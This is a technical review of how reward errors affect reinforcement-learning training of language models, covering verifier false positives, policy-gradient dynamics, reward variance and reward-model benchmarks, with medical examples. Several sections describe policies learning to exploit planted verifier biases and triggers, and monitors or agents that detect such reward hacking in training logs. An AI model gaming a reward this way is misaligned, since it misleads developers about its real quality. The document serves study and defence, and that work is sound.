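A rising reward cannot show whether answers are improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) of all answers are correct. Acceptance rises while correctness falls whenever

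p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p).

If the share of answers that the reward model accepts rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 35%, the reward goes up by a third, but accepted correct answers fall from 54% to 52% of all answers.

Moya and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably separate exploitation from progress using only the training record, which consists of the prompts, the answers, the verifier's verdicts and everything computed from them. The record would be the same whichever of the accepted answers were wrong. Any working detector must therefore use some additional knowledge or assumption about what a correct answer is.

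The *self-internalisation gap* of Mahmoud and colleagues relies on the policy's own understanding of the rubric. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each question. They then measure how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric and without it:

gap = average of [log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it].

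The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with it. This was a good target from the start, since the untrained medical model earned 0.75 from the panel when given the rubric, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak verifier earned without it.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the verifier's own reward gave no sign that training should stop. But the gap measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric, so it cannot measure what the rubric leaves out. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the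 starting model.

Wang and colleagues instead built a detection agent, a language model that searches the training logs for new behaviours. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean reward or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, hypothesises a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs, and narrows down when it began. Over the six hacked runs, the better of two versions placed the onset within 20 steps of the reference on average and cost about five cents per run. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that read a fixed sample of answers raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

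Most of the planted biases left visible traces, such as a repeated phrase or a closing line of self-praise, but a wrong methotrexate schedule would leave no such pattern. All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

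## When do reward errors do little harm, or stall training?

When Wang and colleagues planted biases in eight training runs, the policy exploited the bias in six but never in the other two. A policy can evidently train on a flawed reward without learning to exploit the flaw. Training can also stall even when the reward ranks every output correctly. Both outcomes depend on how the training algorithm moves probability between outputs.

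### How policy gradient moves probability

Developers usually train the policy with a *policy gradient* method, such as GRPO. These methods repeatedly adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed what this does to individual outputs. In the simplest version of their model, each output has its own adjustable number, the *logit*. The policy exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to obtain probabilities. The logit of output y then changes at the rate

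π(y) · [r(y) − V],

where V is the policy's current average score. The part in brackets is the output's *advantage*, so the push on an output is its probability multiplied by its advantage.

In the earlier methotrexate example, the policy gives the wrong dose 2% of the time, and the reward model overrates this answer. The average score at the start is 0.61.

| Answer | Probability | Score | Advantage | Push |
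|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 1 | +0.39 | +0.078 |
| Vague | 78% | 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.087 |
| Wrong dose | 2% | 1.1 | +0.49 | +0.010 |

The wrong dose has the highest score, but training pushes the policy toward the correct answer eight times as strongly because the policy produces it ten times as often. In practice, the algorithm uses only sampled outputs, and if it draws eight for this prompt, there is an 85% chance that none contains the wrong dose.

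A real language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each output a set of numerical features. Raising the probability of one output then raises the probability of outputs with similar features and lowers that of outputs with opposed features.

### Which errors matter

From these dynamics, Shang and colleagues derive five kinds of reward error:

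| Kind | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The incorrect score is below the starting average | Usually little |
| Benign | The starting policy hardly ever writes the output | Little |
| Beneficial | A mediocre output, more common than the best one, gets a low score | Can speed up training |
| Harmful | A bad output scores higher than the best one | Can cause reward hacking |
| Harmful | A bad output, more common than the best one, scores above the starting average but below the best | Can slow training |

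The first kind is benign because any score below the average gives a negative push. Suppose the reward model scored the wrong dose at 0.55 instead of 0. The wrong dose would then rank above the vague answer, which ranking accuracy counts as a mistake, but its push would still be negative. It might gain some probability at first, because the vague answer is losing probability faster, but this would also happen with the correct score of 0.

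An important exception is when the best output gets a low score, because training then pushes the policy away from the answer it should learn. This could happen on many prompts if the reward model gives low scores to terse but correct expert answers.

Random errors in the scores also tend to do limited damage. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of their other features. Correct answers still score 0.6 more on average, so the training signal points in the right direction at 60% of its usual strength. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatically computed rewards, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of these studies, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when none were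 reversed. This tolerance varies, and another model collapsed at 30%.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that, when reward errors are random, wrongly accepting bad answers is often more damaging than wrongly rejecting good ones, even when the gap between the pass rates for good and bad answers stays the same.

An error that the policy can trigger at will is much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which a verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Across these tests, the damage depended on the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage, the same product as in the push formula.

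### Why a mediocre output can trap the policy

Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible outputs. The best has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. The mediocre output starts with a probability of 50%, and the best starts with 5%, 10% or 15%. They trained the policy once on the gold reward and once on a proxy that wrongly gave the mediocre output −1. With the best output starting at 5%, the initial pushes are:

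| Output | Starting probability | Push with the gold reward | Push with the incorrect reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Three bad outputs together | 45% | −0.45 | −0.045 |

With the gold reward, training pushes the policy towards the mediocre output eight times as strongly as towards the best one. The policy soon writes the mediocre output almost every time, while the best output becomes even rarer. The average score is then close to 0.8, so the mediocre output has almost no advantage. The best output has an advantage of 0.2, but it is so rare that it barely affects the policy, and training stalls. With the incorrect reward, the policy moves directly towards the best output. The difference in training time grew as the best output's starting probability fell, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers used sampled outputs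 instead of exact gradients.

They also proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If p is its starting probability, training on the gold reward takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), whereas training on the incorrect reward takes at most on the order of p^(−1). If the best output becomes a million times rarer, the ratio between these bounds only about triples, but the delay itself becomes enormous.

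This error helps only if training continues long enough to find the best output. In the 5% example, the push formula implies that gold reward falls at first. The incorrect reward scores the mediocre and bad outputs equally low, and the mediocre one gets the largest downward push because it is the most common, so some of its probability moves to the bad outputs. A medical developer who scored vague answers as low as lethal ones would run the same risk. On prompts where the policy never found the correct answer, it might give more lethal answers than before.

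The same pull makes some errors harmful even when the correct answer still scores highest. The short methotrexate rubric gives 10 points to the correct answer, 5 to the wrong dose and 2 to the vague answer. Suppose a weak policy writes these answers with probabilities of 5%, 40% and 55%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score is 0.36. The correct answer then gets a push of 0.032, and the wrong dose gets 0.056. Training initially favours the dangerous wrong dose, although the rubric gives the correct answer twice as many points.

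### Should partly correct outputs earn partial credit?

Shang and colleagues tested the same idea on language models by adding two instructions to each of 4,000 general prompts. One such instruction was to start the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with two versions of the reward. The first gave half a point for each instruction the output followed, while the second gave one point for following both and nothing otherwise.

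When the starting model followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the starting model followed the two instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Results were similar with two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families.

However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the setting where it outperformed partial credit, it succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither instruction. This reward provides no signal until the policy happens to produce a fully correct output. If 1% of outputs are fully correct, there is a 62% chance that the 96 outputs the researchers drew per prompt include at least one, but if only 0.1% are, the chance is 9%.

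With other pairs of instructions, the model learned both under partial credit, even though one was much easier at the start. The all-or-nothing reward failed on some of these pairs. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work that began training with partial credit and later switched to the all-or-nothing reward. When the model almost never produced a fully correct output, this schedule did better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

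Most rubrics give partial credit, so a medical policy could earn points for clear language and a list of symptoms while making little progress on the diagnosis. Withholding these points might help if the policy already finds the correct diagnosis occasionally, but if it almost never does, it would have almost nothing to learn from. The experiment used simple instructions that a program could check, so it does not show how often either problem occurs with clinical rubrics.

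### Why an accurate reward can teach almost nothing

For example, a patient might have fever, breathlessness and chest pain caused by a blood clot in the lung, which the policy diagnoses correctly half the time and mistakes for pneumonia the other half. One reward model gives the clot diagnosis 0.9 and pneumonia 0.3. Another scores them almost equally, at 0.71 and 0.70. Both models rank the correct diagnosis higher, so both have a ranking accuracy of 100%.

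The push on the correct diagnosis is 0.15 with the first reward model and 0.0025 with the second. In the simple model with one logit per output and no KL penalty, the second policy therefore takes 60 times as long to reach 90% correct diagnoses. With a KL penalty, longer training cannot close the gap. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the correct diagnosis 99.8% of the time with the first reward model but only 52.5% with the second. If the second model gave both diagnoses the same score, the policy would learn nothing about which is right.

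Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn from the policy, so it is low when the likely outputs have similar scores. The time that policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least a constant multiplied by

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

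A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the minimum training time ten times longer. The actual slowdown can be much worse. In the diagnosis example, the variance differs by a factor of 3,600, so the minimum training time grows 15-fold, while the actual training time grows 60-fold.

When rewards vary little across a policy's outputs, the gradient is small, and Razin and colleagues showed that it cannot recover quickly. This bounds how fast both proxy and gold reward can rise, however accurately the reward model ranks outputs. Their proof covers ordinary language-model policies and many prompts, with or without a KL penalty. The constant in the bound depends on how strongly the network responds to parameter changes. If that response grew enough during training, it could offset some of the delay, but their experiments suggest that it does not.

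In a simpler model with a separate logit for every output, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only needs to score one very good output far above all the others. Which reward model works better also depends on the policy. A reward model that gives a high score to a single excellent answer and the same low score to everything else can quickly improve a policy that sometimes writes that answer, but it barely improves one that never does.

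High initial reward variance does not guarantee steady progress. In the simulation with the mediocre output, the gold reward started with a variance of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the incorrect reward. Training on the gold reward still stalled, because the variance collapsed once the policy produced the mediocre output almost every time.

Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, even if the scores are almost identical.

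### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several rewards, using an existing reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. All rewards were on a common overall scale.

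| Reward | Variance | Ranking accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold reward with reduced variance | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the reward with reduced variance raised gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. During roughly the first pass over the prompts, one of the proxies produced a higher gold reward than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, and gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall because of reward hacking. Training on the accurate rewards also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

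Dividing the scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts leaves those prompts with almost no influence on training, so the slow progress in that run is unsurprising. A proxy's early lead over the unmodified gold reward is more informative. Across the five proxies and the reduced-variance reward, the increase in gold reward after about half a pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy, measured on both kinds of output, was 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the reduced-variance reward, which has perfect accuracy but very low variance. Among the five proxies, those with higher accuracy on the policy's outputs also had higher variance.

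The correlation between variance and the increase in gold reward was weaker in the four other set-ups, at 0.26 to 0.41. These set-ups used a smaller policy and varied its initial training, the gold reward model or the scaling. The correlation between variance and the increase in proxy reward remained higher, at 0.66 to 0.94. Variance therefore seems to predict how fast a policy learns to increase proxy reward, but not whether the reward model gives high scores to the right outputs.

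A second experiment with four public reward models supports this interpretation. The table shows the increase in gold reward for three policies with about a billion parameters:

| Reward model | Pythia, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2, instruction-tuned by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
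| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three policies and produced the largest gains in proxy reward. But it was the least accurate on the policies' outputs and never produced the largest gain in gold reward. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, though some of the differences were small. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GRPO, the four reward models gave nearly the same result on the fine-tuned Llama policy.

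Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance but adds no information. It also amplifies the noise from estimating the gradient with a few samples, and in preliminary experiments it did not change the pattern. GRPO does something similar within each group by dividing by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.71 and 0.70 for the two diagnoses produce the same advantages as scores of 0.9 and 0.3. This helps if the reward model reliably scores the clot higher, but if the 0.01 difference is mostly noise, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as it would on a real difference.

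Rubrics and pass-or-fail rewards often produce exact ties. GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that all have the same score, and Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct verifier. *ReDit* (2025) proposes adding random noise to these rewards to increase their variance, and reports faster training and better results. But the noise contains no information about which of two tied diagnoses is correct. *MMR1* (2025) instead uses reward variance to choose prompts, favouring those on which the policy's outputs earn different scores. This avoids using computation on ties, but it could also exclude difficult cases where the reward model fails to distinguish between outputs.

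### The wrong dose during training

The high-reward-tail theorem of Zhang and colleagues implies that reward errors matter most among the highest-scoring outputs, even if those outputs are rare. The analysis by Shang and colleagues implies that errors on improbable outputs hardly matter. These results are compatible because the theorem describes the optimal policy under the training objective, while the analysis describes a training run of limited length.

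The next table shows the difference by applying the push formula to the methotrexate answers over time, with exact gradients, one logit per answer and no KL penalty. A push of 1 changes a logit by 1 per unit of time.

| Time | Correct | Vague | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| 8 | 58% | 39% | 2.7% |
| 24 | 91% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 99% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 720 | 99% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
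| about 2,400 | about 50% | under 1% | about 50% |

The wrong dose becomes slightly more common, then much rarer, and finally replaces the correct answer. The policy answers correctly 90% of the time after about 23 units, and it takes roughly a hundred times as long for the wrong dose to become as common as the correct answer. A developer who stopped training between these points would see a large improvement and little sign of the reward error. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would still give the wrong dose every time.

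The formal guarantee for improbable outputs is much weaker than this example might suggest. It limits how far training on the proxy can diverge from training on the gold reward, but the limit loosens exponentially with training time. For an answer that starts at 2% probability and has an error of this size, the limit becomes too loose to guarantee anything in less than half a unit of training time.

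The long delay also depends on assumptions that real training does not satisfy. GRPO would magnify the wrong dose's small lead in score. In a group of seven correct answers scoring 1 and one wrong dose scoring 1.1, the wrong dose gets an advantage of 2.6, the same as if it had scored 2. With sampling, the delay would also depend on how soon the wrong dose happened to appear.

Shared parameters could matter even more, because the correct answer and the wrong dose differ by only one word, so reinforcing one probably reinforces the other. If their features had a similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical, the initial push on the wrong dose would rise from 0.010 to 0.080, close to the 0.086 for the correct answer. The theory of Shang and colleagues also covers only one prompt at a time. Many other medicines are taken daily, so training on questions about them could also make "once a day" more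 likely in answers about methotrexate.

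## Do more accurate reward models produce better outputs?

A much more accurate reward model generally produces better outputs. Among reward models that are already fairly good, accuracy is a poor predictor of which one will train the best policy, though it better predicts the results of best-of-n sampling. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose assistants, so its relevance to medicine or law has to be argued case by case.

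### How much improvement to expect

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, express the result of training as a share of the improvement that was possible:

(G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start).

Wen and colleagues measure policy regret with the ratio (G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start). G_start is the gold reward of the starting policy, and G_proxy and G_gold are the gold rewards after optimising for the proxy and for the gold reward itself, with the same settings. Higher values mean less regret. A value of 1 means no regret, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that the policy got worse.

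In the methotrexate example, the flawed reward model raised gold reward from 0.59 to 0.78 at β = 0.1, while a perfect one would have raised it to 0.99. The flawed model therefore achieved 48% of the possible gain (0.19/0.40). At β = 0.02, it lowered gold reward by about 130% of the gain a perfect model would have produced. Its ranking accuracy was 89% at both values of β.

Accuracy would settle the matter if reward errors were pure noise. Wen and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus an independent random error, with both normally distributed. They solve the resulting equations numerically, but for best-of-n the answer reduces to a short formula. If a is the ranking accuracy on pairs of the policy's own outputs, the share of the possible gain is

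sin(π · (a − ½)).

| Ranking accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

Returns diminish as reward models become more accurate. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy adds 28 percentage points, while going from 80% to 90% adds 14. One should therefore expect some levelling off among good reward models even in the simplest case.

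The formula predicts 94% for the methotrexate reward model, far above what the model achieves. The model's error is systematic, because it always gives the highest score to the same bad answer.

### Selecting among finished outputs

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 general preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. In best-of-n with 1,280 samples per prompt, accuracy and the share of the possible gain had a Spearman correlation of 0.75, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

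Choosing the most accurate proxy usually led to good outputs, but not always the best ones. On the researchers' measure, its outputs ranked about as well as if they had come between first and second place every time.

The experiment's design favours accuracy because all ten reward models share a base model and a pool of training data, and differ only in random label errors. If all ten preferred fluent answers to correct ones, the experiment would not show it. Even so, reward models of similar accuracy behaved differently. Stronger selection hardly ever lowered gold reward when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, but it eventually did so under nearly every proxy when the gold model was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped.

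Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found an even closer relationship in *RewardBench 2*, using a more varied set of reward models. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of the answers they chose.

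The relationship was weaker for PopQA, which tests knowledge of often obscure facts. It also depended on which model wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak one because stronger models gave mostly correct answers, so choosing among them made little difference. The gains from selection were also small in the legal experiment.

The quality of a reward model's selections is harder to predict when all the answers are generally good and differ on one point. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of accurate, relevant answers. In each pair, only one answer covers what a particular user wanted to know. Six reward models chose among 16 answers from a small policy, and a larger language model judged the chosen answers against that user's criteria. Benchmark accuracy had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with these judgements. When the same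 reward models trained the policy, the correlation was 0.37.

Ma and colleagues present these figures as strong because two earlier personalised benchmarks reached at most 0.14. But six reward models ranked at random would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The researchers point out that each accuracy score rests on roughly a thousand pairs, which makes the scores reliable but does not make up for having only six reward models. The reward models also had no information about the user, so they could only guess which answer to prefer, much as a reward model without the relevant medical knowledge would.

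### Training the policy

The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61 when Wen and colleagues replaced best-of-n with training by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method. They attribute the drop to best-of-n being more stable and staying closer to the starting policy.

They also varied the KL penalty, which was zero in the main experiment. The correlation was 0.67 with β at 0.05 and 0.48 without a penalty. However, the main experiment found a correlation of 0.61 with the same reward models and no penalty, so much of this difference could be chance.

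Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. They measured its average score on nine benchmarks, which was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, normal labels | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
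| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Very low accuracy clearly hurt the policy. The worst reward model, which preferred the wrong answer far more often than chance, cut the policy's score by 16 points. But the nine reward models in the first row produced almost identical policies, even though their benchmark scores spanned 19 points. The highest PPO result came from one that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

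The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result therefore depends heavily on which rows one includes:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts, including the poor ones | 12 | 0.88 |
| The same without the poor ones | 9 | −0.26 |
| All | 17 | 0.72 |
| All except the poor ones | 14 | −0.72 |

A researcher could report any of these four figures from a single experiment. The strong positive correlations depend on three reward models that no developer would use, and the strong negative correlation depends on five that did not match the policy.

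Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the levelling off. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the comparison leaves out any later decline caused by overoptimisation. The policy may also have had little room to improve. Training the same policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, gave 60.3, which is within a point of all nine results.

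Shang and colleagues found that ranking accuracy was a poor predictor of policy improvement, even across a wide range of reward models. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each with 13 reward models, and repeated every run three times. They measured improvement as the increase in gold reward, which came from ArmoRM, a separate reward model. For some policies, the correlation between accuracy and improvement was negative. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant. The correlations for individual policies were all below 0.4, so none is distinguishable from zero.

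### Matching the reward model to the policy and the prompts

The most accurate reward models that Malik and colleagues used for training were among the least useful. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both descend from the same Llama base model, but different developers had trained them to follow instructions. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, although it performed best of all 17 reward models in best-of-n sampling. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap with the more useful reward models.

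The researchers do not establish the cause, but another of their experiments points to one possibility. Reward models tended to rank text from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's way of writing, at the expense of the skills the benchmarks test. The preference was small, though, and nobody tested whether it explains the training results.

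A mismatch in prompts did less damage. Two reward models that shared the policy's lineage but were trained only on a different set of preference data produced policies 1 to 4 points below the matched group. Combining that data with preferences on the policy's training prompts restored results to about 60. For a hospital or a law firm, this favours adding expert preference pairs on the prompts the policy will be given over downloading whichever reward model leads a public ranking. Malik and colleagues likewise advise applying a leading reward model's recipe to one's own base model and data.

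Other benchmarks would not have revealed the mismatch. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, which was designed to track results after training. It contains 16,038 human preferences between answers from 20 language models, as well as 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers whose correctness can be checked. When Malik and colleagues ran their 17 reward models on it, the three of different lineage scored highest on the correctness part, as they had on RewardBench 2.

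The human preference part also did not expose one of the deliberately poor reward models. That model scored 62.2 there, near the middle of the matched group's range of 59.5 to 63.5, but its policy finished about 4 points below the group's policies. On RewardBench 2, the same reward model scored well below the group. The human preferences were therefore the less sensitive test in this case, perhaps because many of them depend on taste rather than correctness.

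Accuracy in one subject may also be a poor predictor of results in another. Wen and colleagues found that, in best-of-n sampling, improvement on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, code or safety. Mathematics is the closest of these categories to a specialised domain, because general preferences about style help little in checking a calculation. A high score on a general ranking would be similarly weak evidence that a reward model can choose between medical answers.

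This pattern did not hold with PPO, where the correlation between accuracy on mathematics and improvement on mathematics was just 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that the categories affect each other because one policy trains on all of them. Rewording the test prompts also steadily weakened the correlation under PPO, but affected best-of-n less. A developer who tests a reward model on textbook questions and then trains on patients' messages changes the prompts more than rewording does.

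### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three small T5 language models to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using separate reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. The researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted.

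The main weakness is the gold reward, which came from three more reward models of the same kind:

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Each evaluator was less than a point more accurate than the best reward model it was meant to test. Suppose two relevance reward models are right 69% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent of the evaluator's. They would agree with the evaluator in 57% and 54% of cases, so a nine-point difference in accuracy would produce a difference of less than four points in agreement. Random variation between training runs could easily hide a difference that small.

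Judging reward models by which one produces the best policy also favours intermediate accuracy, because most of the models fall in that range. If the choice of reward model made no difference and results varied only by chance, the most accurate of ten would produce the best policy only one time in ten, and one of intermediate accuracy would usually win. To demonstrate a paradox, the study would need repeated runs in which the most accurate reward model consistently did worse, and Chen and colleagues do not report any.

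A less accurate reward model can still produce a better policy for other reasons, such as higher reward variance. In this study, the reward models behind the best relevance and completeness policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, but the one behind the best factuality policy gave less variable rewards. The results are therefore compatible with the idea that accuracy is not all that matters, but they are not good evidence that high accuracy does harm. The policies were also tiny by current standards, and Chen and colleagues call for tests on larger models.

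### Better predictors than accuracy

If accuracy counts the wrong errors, a measure that counts the right ones should predict results better. Shang and colleagues propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which follows from their finding that outputs scoring below the policy's average usually do not gain probability. Let r⁺ be the score of the preferred output, r⁻ the highest score among the rejected outputs, and V the average score of the policy's own outputs for that prompt. Ordinary accuracy requires r⁻ < r⁺. Harm-aware accuracy requires only

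r⁻ < max(r⁺, V).

In the earlier example, the reward model scored the wrong methotrexate dose 0.55 and the vague answer 0.5. This ranking is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because both scores are below the policy's average. If the reward model scores the wrong dose 1.1 and the correct answer 1, the ranking is an error under both measures.

Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated more strongly with the increase in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to lose less of the gain available from the best of the 13. The pattern held with other prompts, another gold reward model and a GPT model as judge. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and giving more weight to outputs that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Shang and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation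 may require more than adjusting ranking accuracy.

The measure also does not penalise a below-average score for even the best output, such as a terse correct answer. That error does harm, and the limitation matters for expert material. The measure does not account for whether the preferred output in a pair is also the best one available.

Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation that Wen and colleagues measured, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. But ranking five answers takes more expert time than comparing two. When the researchers held the number of comparisons fixed, extra answers still improved predictions for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no clear benefit for PPO.

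The choice of answers to compare in the test may matter more. The most informative pairs for best-of-n contain a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO contain a very good answer and a middling one. This difference fits the high-reward-tail theorem, since PPO moved the policy further towards high-scoring outputs. A benchmark of obviously good and obviously bad medical answers would therefore be least informative about the stage of training where most of the risk lies.

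*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the reasoning of reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. Two of these models were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, with Qwen3-14B choosing correctly 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%. Training a policy with Qwen3-14B raised the policy's average score on eight benchmarks from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance collapsed.

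To explain the difference, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive point. RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one illustration, a judge correctly picks a sympathetic reply to someone who froze during a presentation, but only because the reply uses bullet points, so a policy trained on that judgement could learn to write lists.

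The *fidelity score* is the share of all pairs for which both the verdict and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, its correlation with the policies' results was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. The gap was equally large on two other benchmarks.

These figures come from only seven reward models, whose accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged from 73% to 76%. Without one of them, RRM-32B, the correlation for ordinary accuracy rises to 0.81 and the correlation for the fidelity score falls to 0.90. The fidelity score's large advantage therefore depends mostly on identifying one bad reward model. That is still useful, since avoiding a collapse is a main purpose of testing, but it is a single case.

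There is also some direct evidence that a judge can give correct verdicts for unsound reasons. Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge only to give correct verdicts, and its accuracy on their version of RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with it scored 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 with the untrained judge. When they rewarded the judge only if its reasons were also right, its accuracy was similar, at 89.8%, but the policy scored 59.7.

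Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them, so a judge that reasons like Gemini has an advantage. Gemini had the lowest rate of wrong reasons, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3. Two experts can also have different good reasons for the same choice. Lai and colleagues consider this a minor problem because several leading models agree closely with the reference explanations. But if leading models make the same mistake in a field, their agreement would not show that the explanation is right.

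### What carries over to specialised domains

The clearest positive evidence from a specialised field comes from robotics. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score videos of robots from 1 to 5 for progress on a task. They measured accuracy by the average distance between predicted and true ratings, not by ranking pairs. Across three simulated tasks and reward models at different stages of training, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the robot's eventual performance.

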